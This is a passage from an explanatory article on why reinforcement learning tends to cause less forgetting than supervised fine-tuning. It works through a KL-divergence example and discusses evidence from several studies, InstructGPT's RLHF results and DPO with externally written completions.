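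Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples answers the model already finds likely and makes the good ones more likely, while SFT can pull the model toward text it would rarely write. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and otherwise wrongly. Reinforcement learning could reach full accuracy by always using the familiar style, with a KL divergence of −log 0.30, or about 1.2. SFT on answers in the unfamiliar style could also reach full accuracy, but the divergence would be −log 0.01, or about 4.6.

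If that is right, SFT should do less damage when its targets resemble the model's own writing. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that, with one solution per problem, SFT preserved general reasoning better when the solutions came from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning than when they came from a larger model. Lin and colleagues penalised the model during SFT for moving away from the base model. This helped with renamed instructions, though less than varied prompts did, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on the original task.

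InstructGPT doesn't fit this account well. RLHF also trains on the model's own samples, yet without pretraining text mixed in, it lowered InstructGPT's SQuAD score more than SFT on demonstrations did. RLHF may have changed the model more than SFT did, because OpenAI didn't compare the models at equal performance on the new task, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues did. But training on its own samples evidently doesn't protect a model from forgetting if training for the reward changes it enough.

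The explanation also applies less to DPO when other models wrote the completions, as they did for Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs.
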